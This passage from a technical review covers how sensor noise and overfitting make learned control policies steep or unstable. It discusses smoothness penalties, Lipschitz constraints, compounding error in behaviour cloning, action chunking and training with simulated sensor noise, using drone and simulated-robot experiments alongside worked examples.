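Overfitting produces steep slopes between training points. If two recorded readings are 0.01 apart and the noise in the data makes their commands differ by 0.1, a network that fits both has a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them.

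Reinforcement learning can produce a steep policy from clean data too. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a tracking task with one variable, no noise and no complicated dynamics. The policy receives the distance to the goal, and the ideal command equals that distance, so the ideal policy is a straight line of slope 1. The trained policies were closer to a switch between full commands in opposite directions, and they oscillated around the goal. On the example plant, a rule that switches between +1 and −1 at zero would send a state of 0.1 to −0.88 in one step. When the state is near zero, sensor noise determines the direction of the command.

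On a real machine, this switching heats and wears the actuators. In *How to Train Your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) flew a racing drone with the best policy from an earlier training framework, Neuroflight, which had yielded one controllable policy out of dozens. Its motor commands oscillated at up to about 330 Hz. The policy tracked the pilot's commanded rotation rates almost as well as a hand-tuned conventional controller, with an average error of 5.2 degrees per second against 5.0, so tracking error alone would not have revealed the problem. But the drone drew 22.9 amps, compared with 8.1 under the conventional controller. The motors overheated, and the team had to cut the test flights short.

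It is unclear how much of this came from the gyroscope's noise, since the simulator's dynamics were also wrong. By the frequency measure in the table below, the policy's roughness was 3.2 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, so most of it was present before the policy ran on real sensor data.

### Penalties on steep or jerky commands

Changing the reward can make a policy smoother. *How to Train Your Quadrotor* replaced Neuroflight's sum of five reward terms with the geometric mean of three scores, for tracking, small changes in the motor commands, and moderate thrust. A policy therefore cannot make up for a very low score on one by doing well on the others. The new method, RE+AL, also gives the policy its own previous command as an input, since a policy can hardly keep its commands steady without knowing the last one. Training beyond about a million steps continued to improve results in simulation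 but often worsened them on the drone, widening the shift gap. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the simulated dynamics.

The other paper adds two penalties directly to the training objective $J$, a method called conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS):

$$J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert,\qquad \bar s_t\sim N(s_t,\sigma^2).$$

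The temporal penalty compares the commands at two successive inputs. The spatial penalty compares the commands for an input and a randomly perturbed copy of it. The designer sets the perturbation scale $\sigma$ to the expected measurement noise. In a simulator with clean sensors, only the spatial penalty measures how the policy would respond to a sensor error, because successive clean inputs differ only through the plant's motion.

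Both papers report flights with the same type of drone and give the same baseline results. Roughness is the amplitude-weighted average frequency of the motor commands, multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, hand-tuned | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
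| Spatial penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |
| RE+AL | 4.2 | 5.9 | not given |

CAPS cut the current by 79% and the roughness by 96% compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. The spatial penalty alone nearly tripled the tracking error. In simulated benchmarks, three of four training algorithms scored lower on a pendulum task with CAPS because the policies took longer to reach the goal. Lowering the gain slows the example plant's response in the same way. A gain of 1.2 removes a deviation in one step, while a gain of 0.5 takes seven steps to bring it below a tenth of its original size.

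RE+AL suggests that a controller can produce smooth commands without losing this much accuracy. It drew only about one amp more than CAPS, with less than half the tracking error. However, the current varied widely between its policies. RE+AL also changed the reward, the policy's inputs and the manoeuvres used in training, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the spatial penalty on the grounds that the CAPS experiments found temporal smoothing far more influential. The drone flights do not support this, since the spatial penalty alone gave a third as much roughness as the temporal one.

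Filtering a policy's output, without changing the policy itself, can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several standard filters on their tracking task. Two caused overshoot and oscillation, and one made the controller lose control entirely. A filter delays and reshapes each command, so the plant no longer responds as it did in training, and the policy overcorrects.

More recent work limits the slope itself. A policy is Lipschitz-constrained if a constant $K$ exists such that

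$$\lVert\pi(o_1)-\pi(o_2)\rVert\le K\,\lVert o_1-o_2\rVert$$

for any two observations. A sensor error of size $\varepsilon$ can then change the command by at most $K\varepsilon$. In practice many designers use a softer version. *DAMP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, penalises the average of $\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2$ over the states and commands met in training. For a policy that draws a single command from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma_a$, this average works out as

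$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\mu'(s)^2}{\sigma_a^2}\right],$$

the squared slope divided by the exploration variance. If training can adjust $\sigma_a$, it can therefore lower the penalty by exploring more, without flattening the policy. The penalty also covers only states that training visited, so steep regions elsewhere go unpunished.

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) constrains the network's weights instead. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. With suitable activation functions, the product of the layers' limits bounds the policy's slope everywhere, including in states it never visited during training.

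A single limit for all directions can be too coarse, because a robot may need to hold firm in one direction while yielding in another. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) derives its limits from the task instead. It notes that earlier humanoid work typically applied a single limit, mainly to suppress oscillation.

### Compounding error in behaviour cloning

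A cloned policy makes errors even with perfect sensors, and feedback amplifies them as it does sensor noise. The resulting drift away from the expert's states, described earlier, is called compounding error.

For discrete commands, such as moves in a board game, the damage is limited. Suppose the clone chooses a wrong move with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and any mistake ruins every later step. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of ruined steps is at most about $\epsilon H^2/2$, or 5 steps for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$. This argument relies on the clone usually matching the expert exactly, but with continuous commands a clone may never match exactly, even if it is close at every step.

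Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon $H$, even for a very stable plant. They call a plant stable if two runs with different starting states and commands satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{j=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-j}\lVert u_j-u'_j\rVert$$

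for some $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$, so that the effect of any past disturbance dies away exponentially. Both the uncontrolled plant and the plant under the expert have this property. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the $n$ demonstrations contain no noise. The learner does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot practise on the plant or consult the expert again. Its policy must be smooth and use only the latest state, and any randomness in its commands must not depend on the state.

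Under these assumptions, they construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's own states down to a constant times $\epsilon_n$, which falls as a power of $n$. Yet for every learning algorithm that returns such a policy, some problem in the family has an expected extra cost in deployment of at least

$$C_2\min\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ limits the policy's slope and $M$ limits how fast the slope changes. Over 100 steps the factor $1.05^H$ is 132, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. Smoothness penalties offer no protection, because smooth policies are exactly the ones the theorem covers.

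The proof rests on two plants that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each has two state variables, and in the demonstrations that matter the first is always zero. For one setting of the construction's parameter, the first variable evolves as

$$x^{(1)}_{t+1}=1.5\,x^{(1)}_t+0.75\,x^{(2)}_t+u_t\quad\text{or}\quad x^{(1)}_{t+1}=-0.875\,x^{(1)}_t+0.75\,x^{(2)}_t+u_t .$$

The first plant is stable despite the 1.5, because its second variable responds to the first and pulls it back toward zero. Both experts cancel the 0.75 term, and the learner copies this from the demonstrations, which removes the connection that kept the first plant stable. That plant's expert compensates with an extra command proportional to $x^{(1)}$, but this command never appears in the demonstrations because $x^{(1)}$ is zero throughout.

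The learner has to choose a slope $a$ for its response to $x^{(1)}$. A deviation is then multiplied at each step by $1.5+a$ on one plant and $-0.875+a$ on the other. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, makes these factors 1.1875 and −1.1875, so any deviation grows in size by 19% per step on both. Either plant would be stable with no commands at all, but a learner that issued none would fail to imitate the expert. The first deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's rule is too complicated to learn exactly, but a sensor error would have the same effect.

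Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its cost in deployment rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because their effects die out in a stable plant. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor worsens to $2^H$ up to a cap, given enough state variables, and this applies to every policy that learns only from the expert's runs.

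These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary tasks behave the same way. Simchowitz and colleagues prove, for instance, that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrated states are spread out smoothly enough. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured the effect on simulated walking robots whose expert had access to the hidden state while the clone did not. The clone's error, adjusted for the length of the run, rose strongly with the horizon. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which the clone could represent the expert's rule, had found little dependence on the horizon. *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that the main cause is a mismatch between what the expert and the clone can express, rather than a shortage of data. Poor sensors create that mismatch whenever the expert acts on better information than the clone receives.

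Converting the commands to a discrete set is one possible way to avoid this amplification, but the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) takes this approach while keeping the rounding error under control.

### Committing to several commands at once

Many current robot policies predict a sequence of commands from one observation and carry out several before taking another observation, which is called action chunking. The theorem for stable plants does not cover these policies, because most of their commands depend on an earlier state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth if the plant is stable without control. The total squared deviation from the expert's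 path is then at most a constant times the squared imitation error, however long the horizon is.

A small example shows why less feedback can help. Suppose a plant multiplies its state $x$ by 0.9 at each step, but the policy was fitted as if the factor were 0.2, and the policy adds $0.3x$. In the policy's implicit model, the loop multiplies the state by 0.5 and is stable. On the real plant the factor is 1.2, so a deviation grows 4.3-fold over eight steps if the policy gets a fresh reading at each one. If the policy instead issues a chunk of eight commands planned from the first reading, the commands shrink as $0.3x,\,0.15x,\,0.075x,\ldots$, and the plant's own stability eventually reduces the deviation to 75% of its initial size. The deviation shrinks over a chunk only if the chunk has at least six commands.

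The theorem also does not require the policy's implicit model to be accurate, only stable. In a simulated tool-hanging task with exact state readings, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they carried out slightly longer chunks. Predicting a long sequence but replanning after every command did not have the same effect.

Chunking makes control worse on an unstable plant. With a perfect model of the example plant, an error $v$ in the reading at the start of a chunk becomes a state error of $1.2^8v=4.3v$ after eight steps, because the controller uses no new readings to correct it. When Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, performance collapsed. They argue that robot arms usually avoid this problem because the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which makes the combined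 system stable.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that assumption by injecting command errors into twelve manipulation tasks and fitting the rate at which the errors grew or shrank. Errors clearly shrank in few states. Where the rate could be determined, errors often grew, and replanning seldom turned this growth into clear shrinkage. Most of the growth came in the first steps, so short measurements overstate it. Chunking may well work on such tasks, but the stability theorem does not explain why.

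Another explanation is that chunking helps because it predicts commands from past states. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that this itself reduces compounding. Its bound falls from $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for chunks of $k$ commands. For $k=8$, the bound grows by a factor of 1.32 per step instead of 2. The paper also compared chunked policies with delayed ones, which compute a new command at every step but from an older state. The delayed policies did about as well, so the benefit cannot come from making fewer decisions, which is a popular explanation.

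*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that compounding error explains only part of the benefit of executing commands in chunks. When the expert's commands depended only on the current state, chunks clearly helped only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations, where four commands at a time worked best. Whether the expert also relied on the past affected the best chunk length much more than any of the measures against compounding error did.

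### Demonstrations with noise in the commands

For unstable plants, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands as the plant carries them out, but record the command the expert intended. The noise pushes the plant off its usual path, so the records include the expert's corrections. In the two-plant construction, such a push would make $x^{(1)}$ nonzero and reveal the missing part of the expert's rule. White noise is enough, because it displaces the plant most in the directions where errors would grow fastest.

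If the expert keeps the plant stable and both the plant and the policies are smooth, this limits how much the error grows to a factor proportional to the horizon. The guarantee uses an equal mix of clean and noisy runs. With noisy runs alone, a nonlinear plant can drift away from the expert's normal path, and the clone keeps an error that more data cannot remove. On two simulated robots, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, which needs the expert again in every round. Larger noise worked better, within limits, but recording the noisy commands as labels failed badly at the highest noise level.

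Adding noise to the recorded states afterwards, as in the bicycle experiment, cannot show how the expert recovers unless the expert recomputes its commands. Adding noise to the commands during recording captures those recoveries, but the method assumes exact readings of the displaced state. With noisy readings, the clone's gain would shrink as it did in the regressions above, and the clone would learn little from pushes too small to distinguish from sensor noise.

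## Training with simulated sensor noise

A simulator normally gives the policy exact readings. The simplest way to prepare the policy for a noisy sensor is to corrupt those readings during training. At each step, the simulator computes the true state, adds a random error drawn from a distribution the designer chose, and passes the result to the policy. The plant still moves according to its true state, and the reward normally depends on the true state too. The policy therefore learns from the actual effects of acting on wrong readings.

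Suppose training on the example plant finds the rule $u_t=-k\,y_t$ that gives the lowest state variance under the training conditions. The disturbance variance is 0.01, as before. The last four columns show the state variance when this rule runs on sensors with different levels of white noise. All noise levels are standard deviations.

| Training noise | Gain | Perfect sensor | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
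|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.140 | 0.528 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.284 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.196 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.188 |

When the sensor noise is 0.3, training with the same noise cuts the state variance from 0.140 to 0.064. The shift gap falls further, from 0.130 to zero, because 0.054 of it was unavoidable variance from the noise, which is now also present in training. The drop in the gap therefore overstates the benefit. If the sensor turns out to have no noise, the noise-trained rule produces twice the necessary state variance.

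These figures assume that training finds the best gain. In published experiments it sometimes does and sometimes fails completely.

### A penalty on steepness

For behaviour cloning, a simple formula describes the effect of added noise. Take a policy $\pi$ that computes one command from one reading. Each time the training program uses a recorded reading $y$, it adds a fresh error with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the squared fitting error in powers of this noise. He showed that, for small noise, the policy that minimises the noisy error also minimises

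$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\pi(y)-u)^2\big]+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\pi'(y)^2\big]$$

on the clean readings. The first term measures how well the policy fits the recorded commands $u$, and the second penalises steep slopes. With several readings and commands, the penalty adds up the squared slope of every command with respect to every reading.

The result holds only if the sensor errors are small, average zero and are uncorrelated between readings. The loss must be the squared error, although Bishop derives a similar penalty for the loss used in classification. There must be plenty of data, and the model must be flexible enough to represent the average command for each reading. The equivalence holds only at the minimum of the loss. Elsewhere, the loss under noise contains another term, the product of the fitting error and the policy's curvature, which becomes negligible once the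 policy fits the average command.

The penalty counteracts the steep slopes that overfitting produces. In the previous section, two recorded readings were 0.01 apart and their commands differed by 0.1, so a straight line through both has a slope of 10. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best-fitting line has a slope of 5, and with a standard deviation of 0.02 the slope is 0.6. Training with noise deliberately produces the shrinkage from noisy inputs described earlier. This helps if the commands differed by accident, but does harm if the expert's rule really is that steep.

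Larger noise can mix up records that call for different commands. Suppose an expert steers left ($-1$) at a reading of $-0.1$ and right ($+1$) at $+0.1$ to pass an obstacle. With added noise of 0.05, a flexible policy still outputs almost exactly 1 at a reading of $+0.1$. With noise of 0.2, it outputs only 0.24, because about 38% of the training examples at that reading came from the left-steering record. The robot then drives almost straight at the obstacle. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) describes such conflicts in policies cloned from robot demonstrations. Perturbing the network's internal representation of each observation lowered performance, and it was hard to find a noise level that kept different observations from overlapping. These perturbations did not model any particular sensor.

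A designer can also add the penalty to the loss directly, without any noise. Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) recommends direct regularisation for most practical applications. The spatial penalty in CAPS, described in the previous section, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning.

Bishop's formula does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which has no recorded commands to fit. There, the policy lowers its gain because every sensor error produces a wrong command, which moves the plant and reduces reward. The noise also changes which states the policy visits during training. If it makes the plant fail early in every episode, the policy may never see the states in which it could learn the task.

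### The same noise on five simulated robots

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the first systematic tests of the method. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small, limited steps. For each training condition they trained 12 policies for four million steps, and tested each policy in 20 runs. These are the average returns on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot:

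| Noise level in testing | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,724 ± 321 | 3,683 ± 416 |
| 0.2 | 2,522 ± 593 | 3,036 ± 576 |
| 0.4 | 938 ± 309 | 1,304 ± 375 |

At a test noise of 0.2, the clean-trained policies lost 1,202 points, and training with noise recovered 514 of them, or 43%. At 0.4, twice the training level, it recovered only 13% of the loss. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 12 policies, the gain of 514 is slightly more than two standard errors, just enough to pass the 5% significance test that Zhao and colleagues applied. On exact readings, the noise-trained policies did about as well as the clean-trained ones.

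The average return during training was 3,129 ± 402 without noise but only 1,424 ± 473 with it, so a designer who compared training returns would have discarded the better policies. The paper does not explain why policies that earned 1,424 in training earned 3,036 in testing at the same noise level. PPO tries random commands during training, which probably accounts for part of the difference. But the same was true for the clean-trained policies, and their return rose by only about 600 between training and testing.

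The results on the other tasks were mixed. Zhao and colleagues summarise robustness by the area under the curve of return against test noise, and the next table gives this score for observation noise under five kinds of training. The small network has 16 units in each hidden layer instead of 64. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its commands random. The varied-plant condition is a form of domain randomisation in which the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass and friction in each training run but adds no noise to the sensor readings.

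| Task | Standard | Observation noise | Varied plant | Small network | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 966 | 1,456 | 1,114 | 1,244 | 2,443 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 | 1,787 | 1,630 | 1,325 | 1,382 |
| Hopper | 593 | 582 | 734 | 937 | 765 |
| Pendulum | 130 | 54 | 162 | 146 | 122 |
| Double pendulum | 923 | 161 | 1,072 | 1,014 | 956 |

Training with observation noise improved robustness on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, made little difference on Hopper, and made results much worse on both pendulum tasks. The small network had a higher average than the standard one on every task. On Walker2d, the entropy bonus gave a much larger gain than noise did. The researchers also tried adversarial errors, chosen to make the policy's command as large as possible. These did not help consistently, and they more than halved the score on the single pendulum.

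Across seven variants of PPO, training return and robustness were negatively correlated in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance. For observation noise, the correlation ranged from −0.95 on HalfCheetah to −0.03 on the double pendulum, with −0.76 on Walker2d. Each correlation is based on only seven points, so only the HalfCheetah and Walker2d values differ clearly from zero. Disturbances also lower the return during training regardless of what the policy has learned, which can produce a negative correlation by itself. Following a single method over time gives better evidence of overfitting. On Walker2d, training return and robustness first rose together, then robustness fell as training continued.

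### Noise relative to the signal

The most obvious explanation for the mixed results is that a noise level of 0.2 is small for some sensors and overwhelming for others. In the standard single-pendulum task, an episode ends when the pole leans by more than 0.2 radians, so a typical sensor error is as large as the biggest lean possible before failure. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end early, so even a badly disturbed policy keeps collecting useful experience.

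An unstable plant also limits how well any controller can cope with a given amount of noise. Even without disturbances, no controller can hold the example plant's state to a standard deviation below 0.66 times that of white Gaussian sensor noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.13. Even the best controller would then let the state exceed 0.2 in either direction at about 13% of steps, so if episodes ended whenever this happened, few would last long.

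The pendulum policies' scores in other tests show that noise during training had prevented some of them from learning the task. In one test, the readings were exact but the plant's masses fluctuated. The standard double-pendulum policies scored 7,495, while those trained with observation noise scored 313, so the noise-trained policies failed even with accurate readings. On the single pendulum, the standard policies scored 995 ± 8 and the noise-trained ones 775 ± 382. The larger spread would fit about three of the 12 noise-trained policies failing completely while the other nine balanced the pole almost perfectly.

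Noise scale therefore explains much of the pattern in this experiment, which suggests that the noise should be sized separately for each sensor channel. Bordne and Biedenkapp, whose experiments appear below, list using one noise level for every reading as a main limitation of their study.

### Varying the plant instead of the readings

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on varied plants improved robustness to observation noise on all five tasks, even though the training readings contained no noise. Glossop and colleagues found a similar effect on cart-pole when they varied the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass during training, then tested the policies with noise on both the readings and the commands. The average tracking error fell from 2.53 for ordinary PPO to between 0.35 and 0.63, and the widest range of plants gave the lowest error. The ordinary PPO figure has a spread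 of ±5.96, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the difference. The advantage largely disappeared on a quadrotor task.

One possible reason is that training on a wide range of plants forces the policy to use a lower gain. Suppose training includes versions of the example plant that respond three times as strongly to a command, as a lighter cart would. With a gain of $k$, the loop then multiplies the state by $1.2-3k$ at each step, so it is stable only for gains below 0.73. On the ordinary plant with sensor noise of 0.3, a policy with a gain of 0.7 has a state variance of 0.072, compared with 0.140 for the policy trained on that plant alone with perfect sensors. Varying the plant therefore brings most of the benefit of noisy training in this case, without making the readings harder to learn from.

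### When learning itself fails

Glossop and colleagues used PPO and RAP, an algorithm that trains the policy against a population of adversaries, to train cart-pole policies with different levels of white noise. They then tested each policy across a range of noise levels. Policies trained without disturbance almost always performed best, even in noisy tests. When training included noise in the sensor readings, the average return fell to nearly zero.

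Training with noise failed to find good policies that existed at the same noise levels. The clean-trained policies coped well with white noise in their readings, so noise too strong for any policy cannot be the whole explanation. Lack of memory cannot explain the failure either, because the same network achieved good results after clean training.

It is unclear whether more training would have helped. Glossop and colleagues normally trained for one million steps and extended this to 1.5 and 2 million only for PPO with noise on the plant's dynamics, where the noise-trained policies got worse. They suggest that the policies could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. They did not repeat this check for noise in the readings, which did by far the most damage.

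*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also shows that the results of training with noise depend partly on the learning method. A simulated robot navigated using 64 LiDAR readings, with the same noise in training and testing. One method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, treats the place where the robot ended up as the goal and trains the policy to repeat the commands that led there. This method failed as the noise grew, while a version that also learned from failures got worse only gradually under the same conditions. The paper attributes the failure partly to corrupted training targets, since the relabelled goals are themselves noisy readings.

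The most detailed study of such failures is by Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026). They trained soft actor-critic (SAC) for one million steps on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a running two-legged robot (Walker-run). SAC uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return that will follow each command. The critic's training target is the latest reward plus its own prediction for the next step, so overestimates can compound. SAC also stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly.

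Mild observation noise strongly impaired learning on the humanoid and the quadruped. Bordne and Biedenkapp present this as confirmation that noise does more harm in training than in deployment. But their learning curves cover only policies trained at each noise level, so they don't show how a policy trained without noise would perform on the same noisy readings. As they acknowledge, part of the performance loss must also be an unavoidable effect of the noise.

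They suspected that noise is harmful because of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets as training goes on. Zero-mean errors should average out over many samples if all samples count equally. If a network learns too much from its earliest samples and can no longer revise what it learned, the errors in those samples carry extra weight. To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp took the critic's current predictions, added a random offset to each, and trained the network on these new targets for a fixed number of steps. With $L_0$ as the fitting loss before these steps and $L_1$ as the loss after them, plasticity is

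$$\mathcal P=\frac{L_0-L_1}{L_0}.$$

A value near 1 means that the network can still learn new targets quickly, and a value near 0 means that it hardly can.

Bordne and Biedenkapp compared plain SAC with two remedies, resetting all the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored experience, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer. Resets gave higher returns on the humanoid and quadruped, though not on Walker-run, and their average advantage over plain SAC grew with the observation noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets worsened results at every level of observation noise.

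The growing advantage may be overstated, because the comparison divides each score by the best method's score at the same noise level. A small absolute difference therefore counts for more when every method does badly. At the highest observation noise, all methods reached about the same return on the humanoid. Each result also comes from only five training runs.

On the quadruped, most of the runs that failed to learn had also lost almost all their plasticity, though this doesn't establish which came first. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that noise and plasticity loss reinforce each other, but say they did not verify the mechanism directly. Under the highest observation noise on the quadruped, plain SAC's value estimates diverged and training never recovered. The researchers regard this instability as the main cause of failure in the hardest settings, ahead of gradual plasticity loss. Another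 check also provided evidence against simple overfitting as the explanation. Training more often on the same stored samples should make a network fit more of the errors in them, but it did not generally make SAC more sensitive to noise.

Noise had the opposite effect on Walker-run, where it was associated with higher plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that it acted as a mild regulariser by keeping the policy from settling too early on a simple behaviour. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, reports a similar result on HalfCheetah, where policies trained with disturbances sometimes earned more reward under ideal conditions. One of its experiments disturbed the reward rather than the sensor readings, so the evidence about sensor noise is indirect.

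### Noise in the plant and exploration

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that learners trained without noise can outscore learners trained with it, even when both are tested with noise. They built 60 variants of the video games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and trained simple learners that keep a table of values for each state and action. The effect appeared in many of the variants. The title refers to a tennis player who learns the basics indoors before playing in the wind.

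Bono and colleagues added noise to the transitions between states in these games, not to the sensors. They computed the probability of moving from each state to every other state, added a Gaussian random number to each probability, and rescaled them to add up to 1. A ghost in Pac-Man could then make a move that the rules forbid. The learner still observed the exact state of the game, so memory would not have helped it.

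This difference matters because noise in the plant may leave the best policy unchanged. On the example plant with a perfect sensor, the best gain is 1.2 however strong the disturbance is, so training without the disturbance finds the right gain and does so from less erratic data. But white sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the best gain to 0.5, which training without sensor noise cannot find. The Indoor-Training Effect is therefore weak evidence for training on clean sensors.

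Bono and colleagues suggest that exploration decides which learner wins. They measured the share of state-action combinations that only one of the two learners had tried during training. On average, this share was larger in the games where the noise-trained learner won, presumably because the clean-trained learner had missed situations that matter in the noisy game. They also report positive correlations between this share and the clean-trained learner's advantage, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. Under their definitions, positive correlations would mean that a larger share favours the clean-trained learner, which contradicts the averages, so one of the two results probably has a sign error.

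Exploration may matter with noisy sensors too. A policy whose episodes keep ending early reaches few of the states it must learn to handle, which would be consistent with the failures on the pendulum tasks. However, none of the sensor experiments above measured this. Bordne and Biedenkapp name exploration as a question for further work.

### Policies without memory

Zhao and colleagues' policies and Bordne and Biedenkapp's policies compute each command from only the latest reading. Training with noise can teach such a policy to respond cautiously, but the policy still can't combine several readings. Some of the remaining loss may therefore come from the lack of memory, although memory would not lower the state variance on the example plant.

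In one flow-control experiment, filtering the sensor readings largely made up for the lack of noisy training. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) fits a linear state estimator to noise-free data and sets its gain to 0.1, so that it relies mostly on its own predictions. An existing controller used the estimates without retraining. Over eight test cases, its control cost was 74.9, against 71.9 for a comparison policy trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.1 to 7.1, just within the margin of 7.2 that the experimenters had set in advance for counting the controller as no worse.

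### Starting clean and adding noise later

If noise mainly prevents a policy from learning the task, the designer can train it on clean readings first and add noise later. On the example plant, the gain of 1.2 from clean training also keeps the plant stable with the noisy sensor, so further training with noise only has to lower the gain to 0.5. A policy trained with noise from the start also has to learn to stabilise the plant.

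Bordne and Biedenkapp's measurements give some support to this idea. Plasticity fell most early in training, and observation noise made the fall worse. Starting with clean samples might avoid some of that loss, but a policy that has learned to act without noise may be too inflexible to adapt when noise is added.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) uses a clean-first schedule for software agents, where the noise consists of ambiguous user requests and faulty tools. Training starts with no noisy runs. Each time performance stops improving, the training program raises the share of noisy runs by a fixed step, up to half. The rest stay clean so that the agent keeps practising the original task. The same schedule would be easy to apply to simulated sensors, but success with ambiguous requests is weak evidence of how a feedback loop would respond.

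*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy against the worst case within a set of possible environments, and widens the set as training proceeds. It tests the policy under sensor noise, actuator noise and environmental changes that did not occur in training. One baseline uses the full set from the start, which, according to the paper, can cause unstable training or excessive caution. Since the method varies a general limit on how much the environment may change, it does not isolate the effect of gradually raising sensor noise.

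### Choosing the noise

The simulated noise has to be the same kind as the real noise. Suppose the sensor on the example plant has no white noise but has a bias that is constant within each run and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaged over many runs, the rule trained with white noise of 0.3 has a mean squared deviation of 0.27, about twice the 0.14 of the rule trained on perfect readings. If the simulator draws a new bias for each run, the best gain is 1.7, which is higher than the gain learned from perfect readings, and the mean squared deviation is 0.13. But on a sensor with white noise of 0.3, a gain of 1.7 would give a state variance of 0.36.

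The measured error of each sensor is the natural starting point for choosing the size of the noise. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) sets the noise separately for each part of the observation, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for position and velocity and 0.002 for orientation and rotation rate. The policy also receives its own previous command. The simulator adds no noise to this input because its value is known exactly.

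If the measured noise level is uncertain, training with slightly too much noise works better than training with too little in the example plant. When the real noise is 0.3, a policy trained at 0.6 has a state variance 5% above the minimum, while one trained at 0.15 is 9% above it. The advantage holds only if training still succeeds at the higher level, which is doubtful for a task like the pendulum. Raising the level in steps shows where learning begins to fail.

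Training return is a poor guide to this choice, as the Walker2d results showed. Testing both a clean-trained and a noise-trained policy on exact and noisy readings is more informative. If the noise-trained policy does very badly even on exact readings, as on the double pendulum, it has probably not learned the task, and the designer should lower the noise or introduce it later. If the clean-trained policy does better on noisy readings too, as on cart-pole, a better policy exists than the one noisy training found. If both do well on exact readings but neither does well on noisy ones, the sensor may be too poor for any policy without memory.

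## Controllers that use past readings and several sensors

A single position reading gives a puck's location but not its velocity. Suppose a sensor reports the position every 20 ms with an independent error of 5 mm, the puck slides at constant velocity, and the sensor then stops detecting it for 400 ms. A controller that extrapolates from the last two readings predicts the puck's position at the end of that gap with a standard error of 145 mm. If it fits a straight line to the last five readings, the standard error falls to 35 mm.

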